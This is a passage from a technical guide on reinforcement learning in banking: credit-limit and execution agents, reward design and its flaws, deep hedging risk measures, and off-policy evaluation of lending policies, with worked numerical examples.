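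The 24-month totals are hard to interpret because the paper does not separate two possible causes of the losses. If the losses came from exploration, a bank could avoid them with real customers by finishing training in the simulator and freezing the policy. But the simulated probability of default also peaks at 25% in month 4, and the trained policy may lend too much before that peak. In that case, the losses would return with every new group of customers.

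Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting points. In a separate check, the actor-critic agent averaged a profit of about 600 a month on its training customers, with some runs above 1,000, but about 150, give or take 130, on customers it had not seen. Double DQN was much steadier, at about 0.9 on both groups, but leaving every limit unchanged also gives 0.9. The two agents' figures are probably on different scales, because the agents train on differently rescaled profits, so this check can't show which agent is better. A bank using actor-critic would need to train it several times and report the spread, because the best run could be lucky.

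### Whether an agent would adapt better

Bousoulas and Grassitelli accept that a solver is the standard choice when customer behaviour is known and fixed. They argue for an agent because default rates shift and promotions affect spending in real card portfolios. An agent might adapt quickly to these changes while still earning most of what the solver would. They propose running the solver overnight as a benchmark and letting the agent make daily adjustments within set limits.

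The study did not test that advantage. The agents and the solver all faced the same default rates, and Bousoulas and Grassitelli left simulated downturns to future work. They trained agents on early months and tested them on later ones, but the same simulator generated both.

A bank that uses a solver can also adapt by updating its default estimates and running the solver again. Bousoulas and Grassitelli report that this can take several hours for a few hundred customers. That is inconvenient for researchers running many experiments but may be acceptable for a monthly review of credit limits. Their version of the problem also has no constraint linking customers, so a bank could divide the customers among many computers. A cap on the whole portfolio's losses would prevent this simple split, but reinforcement learning agents would also have to learn to respect the cap.

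A useful test would change the default rates partway through and compare a frozen agent, a retrained agent and a solver with updated estimates. *Structural Fine-Tuning under Economic Restrictions* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which a lender uses a risk predictor rather than a trained agent to decide on credit limit increases. A one-off programme pays part of borrowers' medical bills, which changes their risk of falling behind on debts. The lender sees the new results for only a small sample of borrowers. The experiment compares the annual profit from the old predictor with that from versions adjusted to the sample.

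### The simple rival in order execution

Anyone proposing an agent for order execution has to beat a formula that Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published around 2000. It assumes that each sale lowers the price in two ways. A temporary effect reduces what the seller receives for that sale, and a permanent effect lowers the price for all later ones. Selling slowly reduces the temporary cost but leaves the seller exposed to market movements for longer. The Almgren-Chriss formula balances the two by giving the number of shares still to sell at time t:

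shares left = q₀ × sinh(ω(T − t)) / sinh(ωT)

Here q₀ is the size of the order, T is the deadline and sinh is the hyperbolic sine. ω rises with the seller's dislike of risk and the share's volatility, and falls as the temporary cost of trading rises. If ωT is 2, the seller has 32% of the order left halfway to the deadline. A seller who does not mind risk has an ω of zero and sells in equal slices.

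Macrì and Lillo (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Execution when Liquidity is Time-Varying*, trained a Double DQN agent to sell 20 simulated shares, worth $200, in ten steps. When the effects of trading on price were constant, selling in equal slices cost 26.1 cents, and the agent's best schedule cost 26.5 cents. After 10,000 training episodes, the agent had roughly learned to sell in equal slices, a rule that requires no training.

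Macrì and Lillo then ran the kind of test that the Advanzia study lacks. They trained the agent on a mixture of orders in which the price effects either grew or shrank over time, without telling it which. When the effects grew, equal slices cost 23 cents and the agent's schedule cost 13 cents. When they shrank, the costs were 36 and 25 cents. When the agent could not observe the share price, it did slightly worse than equal slices in both cases.

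In the simulation, however, the agent could see the effect of its own trading on the price almost perfectly. An average sale of two shares lowered the price by about 0.2 cents, roughly 200 times the typical random movement in a step. In a real market, other people's trading and news would obscure most of this effect, so an agent would have much more trouble telling which case it faced.

Macrì and Lillo also compared the agent with a solver that was given the direction of change in advance. They call this benchmark unfeasible, because no trader would have that information, and treat equal slices as the natural comparison. The agent's costs were about a cent lower than the solver's. A strategy with less information should not beat a true optimum on average, so the solver's solution was probably not quite optimal for the simulator.

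An agent can also build on the formula. In *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss model for optimal trade execution*, Hendricks and Wilcox (2014) let an agent multiply each scheduled trade by a factor that depends on market conditions. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) reports that this reduced the shortfall by 10.3% compared with the formula alone. The benefit of learning is easy to measure in this design because a factor of 1 gives the original schedule.

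A fair benchmark has the same information, choices and costs as the agent, and its designers tune it with similar care. It must also be usable in the same setting. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026), for example, compares its agents only with schedules that a trader could carry out in the same simulator. A solver with more information is still useful for estimating the most anyone could earn.

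Advanzia's solver is closer to that kind of upper limit, since it plans with the simulator's default probabilities for all 24 months, while the agents receive only the current probability and a 12-month cumulative figure. The main comparison doesn't include an ordinary rule, such as raising the credit limit by a fixed percentage whenever the probability of default is below a carefully chosen threshold. If such a rule earned €400,000 in the same simulation, the bank would have no reason to use either agent, but if it earned €250,000, the agents would look much more attractive, even though the solver still beat them.

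## Writing the reward

Training makes an agent better at increasing its reward, whether or not the reward matches what the bank wants. Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward as written and the result that the bank or its customers want or the law requires. Training results rarely reveal this gap because an agent that exploits it earns a high score, so people have to find it by examining the formula. Rappi's credit limit reward is a good first example because the researchers published the full formula.

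### A credit limit reward, term by term

Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues calculate a customer's expected profit over the three months after a decision:

expected profit = 3 × monthly interest rate × average balance × (1 − PD) − provision

provision = PD × LGD × [balance + CCF × (limit − balance)]

PD is the probability of default, and LGD (loss given default) is the share of the debt that the lender loses if the customer defaults. The part in square brackets is the exposure at default (EAD), the amount the customer is likely to owe when they default. It includes some of their unused credit because people in financial trouble often draw on it before they stop paying. The credit conversion factor (CCF) is the share of unused credit they draw. For each of Rappi's past defaulters, the researchers divided the increase in debt during the billing period of the default by the credit unused at the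 start of that period. They used the average as their estimate of the CCF.

The reward for raising a limit is the expected profit with the increase minus the expected profit without it. Leaving the limit alone always scores zero.

Suppose a customer owes $400 on a card with a $1,000 limit and pays 3% interest a month. Her PD is 10%, the LGD is 80% and the CCF is 50%. The lender is considering raising the limit to $1,500, and its model predicts that her average balance would then be $450 instead of $400.

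| | Limit stays at $1,000 | Limit rises to $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected interest | $32.40 | $36.45 |
| Provision | $56.00 | $76.00 |
| Expected profit | −$23.60 | −$39.55 |

The increase scores −$15.95, so the agent should leave the limit unchanged. Without the CCF, the provision would cover only the $400 she already owes. It would be $32 under either limit, so the increase would score +$4.05 and the agent would raise the limit. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale, where including the CCF was a major factor in what their agent learned.

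Leaving the limit unchanged earns a reward of zero, even though the lender expects to lose $23.60 on this customer. The lender can therefore use the reward to compare two actions for her, but not to judge whether she is profitable. The agent also cannot lower her limit, because the researchers left reductions out of the study, citing the damage they could do to a lender's reputation.

The interest term depends on a prediction, which adds another source of error. In the example, the entire interest gain comes from a predicted $50 rise in the average balance. On test data, the Rappi model's typical error was $132 (root mean squared error). Some of this error cancels out because the same model predicts the balance with and without the increase. But Rappi had chosen who received the 3,290 past increases in its data, and those customers may have borrowed more for reasons other than the increase.

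A randomised trial in Turkey, cited by Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues, provides better evidence on this point. Borrowing rose in the first quarter by 0.11 lira for each lira of extra credit. At that rate, a $500 increase would add $55 of debt, close to the figure in the example. If the other figures stayed the same, the formula would favour an increase only for customers with a PD below about 2.4%.

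### What the Rappi agent learned

The trained agent recommended increases for 19% of customers. It favoured people who used 20% to 40% of their limit and those who paid off more than 90% of what they owed. It rarely chose anyone with two late payments in the past three months.

It also favored customers who were paying higher interest rates. The formula rewards this because each extra dollar of debt earns the lender more at a higher rate, and it has no term for the cost of that interest to the customer. If the customer in the example paid 5% a month instead of 3%, the expected gain in interest would rise from $4.05 to $6.75.

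Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues suggest why the agent favored customers who pay in full. With a higher limit, these customers might spend more and start paying interest if they no longer cleared the balance. If that is right, the agent made a profit by moving people from free use of the card into debt. A lender may consider this ordinary business, but it should choose it knowingly.

The agent recommended increases for 19% of customers, and these accounted for 46% of the extra provisions that Rappi would have needed to raise every eligible customer's limit. Each recommended increase therefore required about 2.4 times the provision of an average increase. The agent was less likely to choose customers with high limits, so the difference probably comes from the higher default risk of the customers it chose.

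All these results come from simulation. The agent earned more than giving increases at random, giving them to everyone, imitating Rappi's past decisions, or following any of several simple rules, such as choosing customers with high credit bureau scores. However, the comparison used the reward that the agent was trained to maximize, while people had designed the alternatives for other purposes.

Another problem with the study is that a training run goes through the customers one after another instead of following each customer over time. The researchers set the discount factor to 1 to favour long-term rewards, but a later reward comes from a different customer, not from a later quarter. The state includes the total change in provisions so far, yet no customer's reward depends on that total. The best policy is therefore to raise a limit whenever the formula gives a positive number. A lender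 could calculate this policy directly from the simulator's predictions without training an agent.

### What three months of profit leave out

Many defaults happen long after the limit increase that contributed to them. The provision is supposed to count expected losses in advance, but the Rappi formula applies the same PD, estimated before the decision, to both options. It therefore assumes, as Advanzia's simulator does, that extra credit does not make a customer more likely to default. If the increase raised the PD in the example from 10% to 11%, the reward would fall from −$15.95 to −$23.96.

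The short period can also make an increase look worse than it is. The lender sets aside the extra $20 only once, while the higher limit might bring in another $4.05 every quarter. If the customer's risk and behaviour didn't change, the interest would cover the provision after five quarters. A longer period would correct this, but the lender would have to forecast balances further ahead and wait longer to check the forecasts.

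The reward also omits the cost of funding. If the lender pays 1% a month for the money it lends, the additional $50 of debt costs it $1.50 over the quarter, more than a third of the expected gain in interest. Lenders also need capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses beyond those covered by provisions, and shareholders expect a return on it. Capital matters most when many customers default in the same recession, but the sum of each customer's expected profit is the same whether defaults are likely to come one at a time or all together.

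Harm to customers is harder to include in the reward. A customer can be profitable for years while paying mostly interest or borrowing elsewhere to keep up the payments, and the reward counts those payments as income. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues cite American research in which higher credit limits led to significantly more debt, regardless of how much of their existing limit people were using.

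A lender could add a penalty to the reward for each increase that takes a customer's repayments above a set share of her income. But if the penalty is $50, the agent will still recommend an increase with an expected profit of $60 before the penalty. To rule out a result regardless of profit, the lender needs a limit outside the reward.

### Rescaling that hides large losses

Even a reward that includes every relevant loss can lose that information before it reaches the agent. Neural networks often train badly on very large numbers, so researchers rescale rewards. For their Double DQN agent, Bousoulas and Grassitelli use:

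scaled reward = tanh(profit / 2000)

The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero, then flattens towards 1 for large gains and −1 for large losses. Bousoulas and Grassitelli chose it to stop extreme values from dominating training.

| Profit | Scaled reward |
|---|---|
| €2,000 | 0.76 |
| −€1,000 | −0.46 |
| −€4,000 | −0.96 |
| −€10,000 | −1.00 |

A loss of €10,000 is €6,000 worse than a loss of €4,000, but their scaled rewards differ by only 0.04. This can change the agent's decisions. Suppose one action loses €1,000 for certain, while another has an equal chance of earning €2,000 or losing €10,000. The gamble loses €4,000 on average, but its average scaled reward is about −0.12, compared with −0.46 for the certain loss, so the agent would learn to gamble.

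The effect on Advanzia's agent depends on where the researchers applied the function, which their paper leaves unclear. If they applied it to each customer's expected monthly profit or loss, which is rarely more than a few hundred euros in the simulation, it would make little difference. But the printed formula applies it to the total profit from all customers and all months so far. On amounts that large, the function would be almost useless for training, because profits of €24,000 and €31,000 would both score 1.00. A running total would also count the first month's profit 24 times over two years and the last month's only once. The published rewards are too small to fit this formula, so the software probably calculates them differently, but a reviewer would need to check the code to confirm that.

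Dividing every profit by the same number avoids the problem, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Other methods stabilise training without changing the reward. The Double DQN agent already uses one, the Huber loss, which limits how much a single surprising result can change the network.

Bousoulas and Grassitelli report a correlation of 1.0 between their Double DQN agent's reward and profit, and conclude that the reward is a "faithful proxy" for the economic objective. But they calculated the reward by rescaling the profit, so the correlation doesn't show that either one measures that objective well. For the actor-critic agent, which used a different rescaling, they instead recovered the profit by undoing the rescaling of the reward, and found a correlation of 0.997.

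If the simulated profit leaves out the effect of debt on default, the reward leaves it out too, and the correlation remains perfect. A correlation this high suggests that the training runs stayed on the nearly straight part of the tanh curve, in which case they provide no evidence about how the reward responds to large losses. A better check would compare the reward with something the lender measured separately, such as the cash it collected from the same accounts over the next two years or the number of those customers who fell into arrears.

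The researchers suggest that future work penalise volatile profits. That would make the agent more cautious, whereas the tanh function makes it less cautious about large losses.

### A benchmark that moves with the agent

An execution agent's reward compares its prices with a benchmark, and the agent's own orders can move that benchmark. RBC Borealis illustrates this with an order to buy 2,250 shares immediately. Only 500 shares are on offer at the lowest price, 166.00. The buyer takes those, then everything on offer at 166.01 and 166.02, and gets the rest at 166.03, so the next buyer has to pay at least that much.

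The reward for the first version of RBC's Aiden depends on the agent's shortfall against the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which includes the agent's own trades. Suppose the price is $10.00 when an order arrives. Other traders exchange 60,000 shares at that price, and the agent buys 40,000 at $10.10 because its own buying pushes the price up. VWAP is then $10.04. The agent has paid 10 cents a share more than the arrival price, but its shortfall against VWAP is only 6 cents.

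If the other traders' price is unaffected, the relationship is:

shortfall against VWAP = (1 − agent's share of volume) × (agent's price − other traders' price)

If the agent accounted for 5% of the volume, its shortfall against VWAP would be 9.5 cents, so using VWAP would hide very little of the cost. At 80% the shortfall would be 2 cents, and at 100% it would be zero, whatever price the agent paid.

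The distortion grows when the agent's buying also raises the price that others pay. The next table compares two hypothetical ways to buy the same 40,000 shares, with other traders again trading 60,000.

| | Patient buying | Aggressive buying |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's average price | $10.05 | $10.10 |
| Other traders' average price | $10.00 | $10.08 |
| VWAP | $10.02 | $10.088 |
| Shortfall against VWAP | 3 cents | 1.2 cents |
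| Shortfall against arrival price of $10.00 | 5 cents | 10 cents |

A reward based on VWAP favours aggressive buying, even though the client pays $2,000 more. An agent could learn to buy this way without anyone at the bank intending to move the price.

A reward based on the arrival price avoids this fault, but market movements can mislead the agent. If prices were rising during the training period, buying early will usually have been cheaper, and the agent may learn to rush its purchases for that reason alone. VWAP may be the better choice for small orders, which have little effect on it. For large orders, a bank should at least report the shortfall against both benchmarks.

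Neither reward can include price impact if the training market doesn't simulate it. If a simulator only replays past prices, the agent's orders don't move the price, so buying everything at once looks cheap. The simulator in *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* makes impact grow with the square root of volume, so an order four times as large moves the price twice as far. The impact then fades over time.

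### Rewarding the final result of a hedge

A hedging agent can earn money on most days and still fail at its job if it loses heavily on the worst ones. The amount it earns on average is therefore a poor reward. Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, instead start from the final result for a bank that has sold options:

final profit or loss = −Z + p₀ + trading gains − trading costs

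Z is what the bank must pay out on the options, and p₀ is the cash it starts with, such as the price its client paid. The trading gains come from the shares or other instruments the bank holds as a hedge. The agent chooses those holdings to minimise a risk measure of the final result.

A risk measure turns the range of possible results into one number, the least cash the bank would have to add to make its position acceptable. Buehler and colleagues require the measure to have three properties. A position that always does at least as well as another must not count as riskier. The risk of a mix of two positions must not exceed the weighted average of their risks. And adding $1 of cash must reduce the measured risk by $1.

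One common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 95% level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Suppose two hedges each have 20 equally likely results. The first loses $1 in 19 of them and $10 in the other, while the second always loses $2. The average loss is $1.45 for the first hedge and $2 for the second, so an agent rewarded for minimising average loss would choose the first. The worst 5% is one result out of 20, so the CVaR is $10 for the first hedge and $2 for the second, and an agent rewarded for minimising CVaR would choose the second.

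Training software can calculate CVaR without sorting the results. *Deep kernel hedging* (2026) uses the standard formula:

CVaR = the lowest possible value of ζ + (average excess of losses over ζ) / α

α is the share of worst cases, and the software searches for the best threshold ζ while it trains the agent. The hedge that sometimes loses $10 exceeds a threshold of $1 by $9 in one case out of 20, or by $0.45 on average. Dividing $0.45 by an α of 5% gives $9, and adding the $1 threshold gives $10.

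CVaR does not fit the Q-learning update, which adds up rewards from separate steps. Whether a loss is among the worst 5% depends on all the other results, so CVaR cannot be calculated for a single trade. Deep hedging therefore simulates thousands of complete price paths, calculates the final result for each and adjusts the network to reduce the CVaR of the whole set.

An older alternative is to minimise the squared difference between the hedge's value and what the bank owes. *Deep kernel hedging* points out that this penalises gains and losses equally, so finishing $10 ahead counts as badly as finishing $10 behind. That makes sense if the bank wants to match the option as closely as possible, but it means the agent is partly trained to avoid profits.

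If training can choose the starting cash as well as the hedge, it can lower CVaR without limit by adding cash, however poor the hedge is. Each extra dollar reduces the measured risk by a dollar. The bank therefore has to fix the starting cash or determine the option's price separately. One method is to find the price at which selling the option leaves the bank's measured risk no worse than not selling it.

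Buehler and colleagues subtract trading costs from the final result, so a dollar spent on trading counts the same as a dollar lost on the option. *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions* (2026) leaves transaction costs out of the loss and adds separate penalties for costs and turnover to the loss's CVaR at the 95% level, because hedges with the same final loss can involve very different amounts of trading. Separate penalties let a bank discourage excessive trading directly, but the bank has to choose their weights. A penalty on average costs can also understate the risk if trading is most expensive on the days when the hedge loses most.

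### When a hedge becomes a bet

A hedging agent can also improve its score by speculating. If share prices in the simulated market tend to rise, holding more shares than the hedge requires makes money on average. *Deep Hedging* (2021), a later paper from the same line of research, describes the result as a mixture of the intended hedge and a strategy that trades for profit. It removes the incentive to speculate by changing the probabilities in the simulated market so that no trade makes money on average.

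*Is the difference between deep hedging and delta hedging a statistical arbitrage?* (2024) tests how much the choice of risk measure matters. In delta hedging, the bank holds enough shares to cancel the option's sensitivity to the share price. The researchers subtract that holding from the trained agent's holding and assess the extra position that remains as a separate trading strategy. If this extra position has no risk under the chosen measure, the agent can add to it without penalty.

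The researchers describe agents trained on CVaR at low levels as having a strong speculative element that makes them unsuitable in practice. This is because CVaR at a level of 10% averages the worst 90% of results, which is close to a plain average, so profitable bets improve the score. At 85% and above, the extra positions were risky and lost money on average, which suggests that the agent held them to improve the hedge. They also warn that removing profitable trades from the simulated market may not prevent all speculation, because some speculative strategies don't meet the formal definition this remedy relies on.

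*Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) looked for strategies that "exploit the blind spots of the risk measure" and found none when that measure was CVaR at 95%. The test covered one position, a pair of options with 63 days to expiry. The two studies support using a high CVaR level, but the 85% threshold comes from one simulated market. A bank whose simulator has stronger price trends might need a higher level.

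With a level as high as 99%, only one simulated path in a hundred directly affects the score, so the bank needs many more paths to train the agent reliably. Improving results on the other 99% of paths also does little to raise the score.

### Putting a price on late payments

The reward for a payments agent has to put a price on something that no market prices. In the model by Castro and colleagues, a bank's cost for the day is:

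cost = 0.1 × money set aside in the morning + 0.2 × payments delayed in each period + 0.4 × borrowing at the end of the day

The reward is the negative of this cost. Two of the three weights have some support in the data. Canadian banks rarely took end-of-day loans from the central bank, which charged a quarter of a percentage point above the overnight market rate for them. The banks also set aside substantial sums in the morning, though not enough to cover all their payments, which suggests that setting money aside costs less than borrowing at the end of the day but is not free. The cost of delay depends on banks' contracts with their clients, which the researchers could not see, so they assumed a value between the other two weights.

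That assumption can determine the policy. Suppose a bank has to pay 5 in the morning and nothing in the afternoon, and will receive 4 in the morning that it can use only in the afternoon. Setting money aside costs 0.1 per unit. If delaying payments costs 0.2 per unit, the bank should set aside all 5, at a cost of 0.5. If delay costs 0.05 per unit, it should set aside only 1 and make its clients wait until the afternoon for the other 4, at a cost of 0.1 for the money and 0.2 for the delay, or 0.3 in total.

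Castro and colleagues saw a similar change when they varied the delay cost from 0.01 to 0.3. The agents' total costs changed fairly little when the delay cost was above 0.1, the cost of morning money. Below 0.1, the agent with fewer payments to make learned to set aside less of its own money and wait for the other bank's, which improved its reward because the other bank was providing the funds. If both banks followed this policy, each could be left waiting for the other. The brute-force benchmark minimises the two banks' combined cost, but neither agent's reward includes the other bank's cost.

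The length of a period also matters, because the weight of 0.2 applies to each period of delay. Holding a payment for half a day incurs a penalty of 0.2 per dollar in the two-period model, but six times as much in the twelve-period model with the same weight. Changing how often an agent acts therefore changes the priorities set by the reward, unless the designer adjusts the penalties too.

The researchers also acknowledge that the reward penalizes delaying an urgent payment no more than delaying any other payment of the same size. Banks must make some urgent payments to the institutions that clear and settle trades, and regulators may impose extremely high penalties for failing to do so. A bank could give urgent payments a separate, much higher weight in the reward, or require the system to send them before the agent decides anything else.

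### Reviewing a reward

A review should begin before training, while the reward is still easy to change, and should include people who did not write it. The reviewers should first list the harms that the reward omits, by asking what could happen to everyone the agent's actions affect after it receives its last reward. For a credit card, that would include the customer who defaults in the second year, her other lenders and the department that collects the debt. For each omission, the bank should record whether it will add a term, impose an outside limit or accept the gap, and why. It should also choose a few measures to track but keep out of the reward, such as the share of customers making only minimum payments. If the reward rises during training while these measures get worse, the agent may be exploiting a gap.

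The reviewers should then look for the worst behaviour that would earn a high score. With a simple formula, they can do this by hand. The Rappi reward is highest for a customer with a low PD and a high interest rate whose balance would rise sharply. For example, a customer who always pays in full has an average interest-bearing balance of zero. Suppose her PD is 1% and her card charges 5% a month. If a $500 increase led her to carry an average debt of $450, the expected interest would be about $66.80 and the extra provision only $2. The increase would score almost $65, far more than any plausible increase for the customer in the earlier example. The bank has to decide whether it wants an agent that favours increases for such customers.

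More complicated rewards require a computer search. The bank can train an agent briefly, pick out the decisions with the highest rewards and have experienced staff examine them. An even simpler test for a hedging agent is to train it with no liabilities to hedge. Buehler and colleagues note that a bank with no liabilities may still profit from trading if its hedging instruments have positive expected returns. An agent that takes large positions when it has nothing to hedge is therefore betting on returns in the simulated market.

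Finally, the reviewers should change the weights and see which decisions change. For the customer who owes $400, raising her limit is worthwhile only if the CCF is below about 10%, or if her average balance would rise by at least $247 instead of $50. Both are far from the original assumptions, so the decision to leave her limit alone is fairly secure. A lender can run the same calculation across its portfolio and count how many decisions would change if the CCF were 40% or 60%.

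Rescoring a finished policy this way is quick, but it can't reveal behaviour that the agent would learn only under different weights. To find that behaviour, the bank has to retrain the agent several times for each set of weights, because results vary by chance between training runs. The weights it tests should be close together wherever behaviour might change quickly. In *A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems* (2007), the money that banks set aside follows an S-shaped curve as delay becomes more expensive relative to funding. Changing the delay cost makes little difference at either end of the curve and a large difference in the middle. A bank that tested only a very low and a very high value would miss how sensitive the policy is between them. If the bank's estimate of the delay cost falls on the steep part, it needs better evidence for that estimate before it trains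 the agent.

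## Evaluating a lending policy from past records and live trials

Before a trained lending policy affects any customer, a bank needs to estimate how much the policy would earn and how many borrowers would default. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records produced under another policy, usually the bank's current rules. It is cheap and puts no customer at risk, but it requires overlap, meaning that the current rules must sometimes have led to the actions the new policy would take. Lending records often have little overlap, in which case the bank needs a live trial.

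### What lending records leave out

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) simulates a lender that never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid and records a reward of zero for the rejection. The accounts therefore show the loss from a bad loan but not the income lost by rejecting a good customer.

The loans a bank granted can also be a poor guide to the ones it refused. Suppose 1,000 applicants had low credit scores, and loan officers approved 100 of them, mostly people with a good letter from an employer. If 6% of those 100 defaulted, a model that uses only the scores will predict 6% for all 1,000. If the other 900 would have defaulted at a rate of 15%, the default rate from approving everyone would be 14.1%.

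Even for approved customers, the bank knows only what happened under the terms it offered. An applicant who refused a loan at 9% might have accepted 7%, but the bank doesn't know whether she would have repaid it. A cardholder's records show how much she borrowed with a €1,000 limit, but not what she would have done with €1,500. Collecting more records under the same rules doesn't provide this information.

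### Weighting past decisions

Importance weighting uses the cases in which the old policy happened to take the action that the new policy would take. The rarer such a case was, the more it counts:

estimated value = average over all records of [π(a | s) / b(a | s)] × r

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action a in state s, b(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy took it, and r is the reward that followed.

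Suppose a bank has 10,000 similar customers and raised the credit limits of 2% of them, chosen at random. It now wants to evaluate a policy that would raise everyone's limit. Only the 200 customers who received an increase count, and each has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50. The other 9,800 have a weight of zero. If 10 of the 200 default at a loss of €1,000 each and the other 190 earn the bank €40 each, the estimate is:

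50 × (190 × €40 − 10 × €1,000) / 10,000 = −€12 per customer

Despite the 10,000 records, the estimate is only as precise as one from a sample of 200. Its standard error is about €16, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −€43 to +€19, and the bank cannot tell whether the policy makes or loses money. If seven customers had defaulted instead of ten, the estimate would have been a profit of €3.60.

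Importance weighting requires overlap, and the bank must know or correctly estimate the old policy's probabilities. The recorded state must also include everything that influenced both the action and the result. Random selection guarantees this in the example, but ordinary lending decisions rarely do.

When a policy makes several decisions about each customer, the weights multiply:

weight of a sequence = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂)] × …

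Suppose the bank raised the limits of a new random 2% of customers every quarter, and the policy being evaluated would raise every limit every quarter. After two quarters, a customer whose limit had been raised both times would have a weight of 2,500, and the bank could expect to find four such customers among its 10,000. After three quarters, a customer with three raises would have a weight of 125,000, and the expected number of such customers would be 0.08.

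The number of matching records also shrinks when the policies mostly agree, but more slowly. If the old policy had an 80% chance of making the new policy's choice each time, 41% of customers would still match after four decisions, but only about 1% after 20. A collections agent that acts every week makes 20 decisions in under five months. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records makes the estimate steadier, but it doesn't add any matching records.

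If past decisions followed a fixed rule, the records may contain no matches even for a single decision. If a bank raised limits for everyone with a credit score above 700 and for nobody else, a policy that would also raise them at 650 has no matches at that score. Every record there gets a weight of zero, so the formula in effect counts the new increases as earning nothing. The bank can still compare customers just above and just below 700, who are probably much alike, but it learns little from this about customers at 650.

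In *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2022) extend off-policy evaluation to records produced by decision rules with little or no randomness. They prove that their estimate approaches the true value as the number of records grows. Their method is for one-off decisions, and they tested it on coupons from an online platform, where a mistake costs much less than a bad loan. A bank that expects to evaluate new policies later would do better to add a little random variation now, within safe limits, and store the probability of each action with the decision.

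### Fitted Q evaluation and the doubly robust estimator

Instead of looking for matching cases, a bank can fit a model that predicts the results of the new policy. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) introduced a method called fitted Q evaluation, which calculates a target for each record:

target = r + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′)

The sum covers the actions available in the next state. The bank fits a model to predict these targets from the state and action, uses the model's predictions to calculate new targets, and repeats. If Q starts at zero, the first model predicts only the immediate reward, and each later model includes rewards from one more step ahead. The bank then estimates the policy's value by averaging Σ π(a | s) × Q(s, a) over customers' starting states.

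The calculation resembles Q-learning, but it uses the value of the action the new policy would take next, even if another action is worth more. In the earlier Q-learning example, the reward was 4 and the best next action was worth 20, so the target was 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. If the new policy would choose an action worth 15 instead, the target is 4 + 0.9 × 15 = 17.5.

Fitted Q evaluation doesn't need the old policy's probabilities and avoids multiplying weights. However, the model must be flexible enough to represent the true values, and the records must cover the states and actions that the new policy would reach. Where the records don't, the model extrapolates from other cases, and the bank can easily miss this because the resulting estimate looks ordinary. With importance weighting, the bank can see when few or no records match the new policy.

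The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods. For a single decision, with w as the importance weight:

estimated value = average of [Σ π(a | s) × Q(s, a) + w × (r − Q(s, recorded a))]

The first term is the model's prediction for the new policy. The second corrects that prediction using the model's errors on the matching cases. Suppose the model predicts a profit of €10 from every increase in the 10,000-customer example. The 200 customers who received one produced an average loss of €12, which is €22 below the prediction, so the corrected estimate is €10 − €22 = −€12.

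With enough data, the estimate is correct if either the model or the probabilities are correct, which explains the name. It still needs overlap and a state that omits nothing important. The correction leaves the standard error at €16 here because the model treats all customers alike. A model that distinguished customers who were likely to default would reduce the error. For repeated decisions, a bank can apply a correction at each step, using predictions from fitted Q evaluation.

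### When past decisions depended on missing information

If loan officers or collectors acted on something the records omit, both parts of the doubly robust estimator can be wrong in the same direction. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) measured this error in a simulator with a million loans. The simulated borrowers differ in ways the records omit, such as how easy they are to reach, and the lender tends to send visitors to the hardest cases. In the records, visits are therefore associated with poor results, even though a visit makes any given borrower more likely to pay.

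One of the tested policies begins by sending someone to visit every eligible borrower and offer a 27.5% discount. In simulation, it recovered an average of $226 per loan over nine months, more than the lender's existing practice ($209) or either of the other two policies. The doubly robust estimate of its recovery from the records was about $50 too low on average, so the best policy usually appeared to be the worst and ranked first in only one of 20 runs.

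Common checks would not have revealed the problem. Several estimation methods agreed closely, but they reduce to almost the same calculation when used with the study's simple tables. A more flexible model that used 15 facts about each loan and borrower made a similar error. The doubly robust method's 90% intervals contained the true value in two of 20 runs.

The simulated lender also made 8% of its decisions at random. Hidden traits could not influence these, and estimates based only on those decisions showed no clear bias. But the lender spread its random choices over 44 combinations of contact and discount, so only about 1,350 of roughly 59,000 random decisions matched any given policy. The estimates were so noisy that they identified the best policy in only six or seven of 20 runs.

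A bank with two or three candidate policies could therefore learn more by randomising only among the actions that those policies recommend. In the simulation, this randomness lowered a recovery score by only about half a percent. Prado and colleagues did not fit their simulator to a real loan portfolio, so neither that drop nor the $50 error is a forecast for a particular lender. Their cash figures also leave out the cost of the visits, which could change the ranking.

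### Why rarely tried actions look too good

Small samples cause a further problem when a bank also trains a policy on its records. Suppose every interest rate a lender quotes earns an average of €100 per loan, with a standard deviation of €300. The estimated average for a rate quoted 900 times has a standard error of €10. For a rate quoted nine times, the standard error is €100, and there is about a one-in-six chance that the rate will appear to earn €200 or more. With ten such rates, the chance that at least one looks that good is about 82%. An agent that picks the rate with the highest estimate will therefore usually pick a rarely quoted one.

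An offline agent cannot try the rate and discover the error. Conservative Q-learning, introduced by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = ½ × average of (Q − target)² + α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

The first term keeps estimates close to the recorded results. As a tutorial, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), explains, this anchors the values of actions that appear in the records, so the penalty mostly lowers the others. For a one-off decision with a separate estimate for each action, the lowest loss comes from setting:

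adjusted value = fitted value − α × [π(a | s) / b(a | s) − 1]

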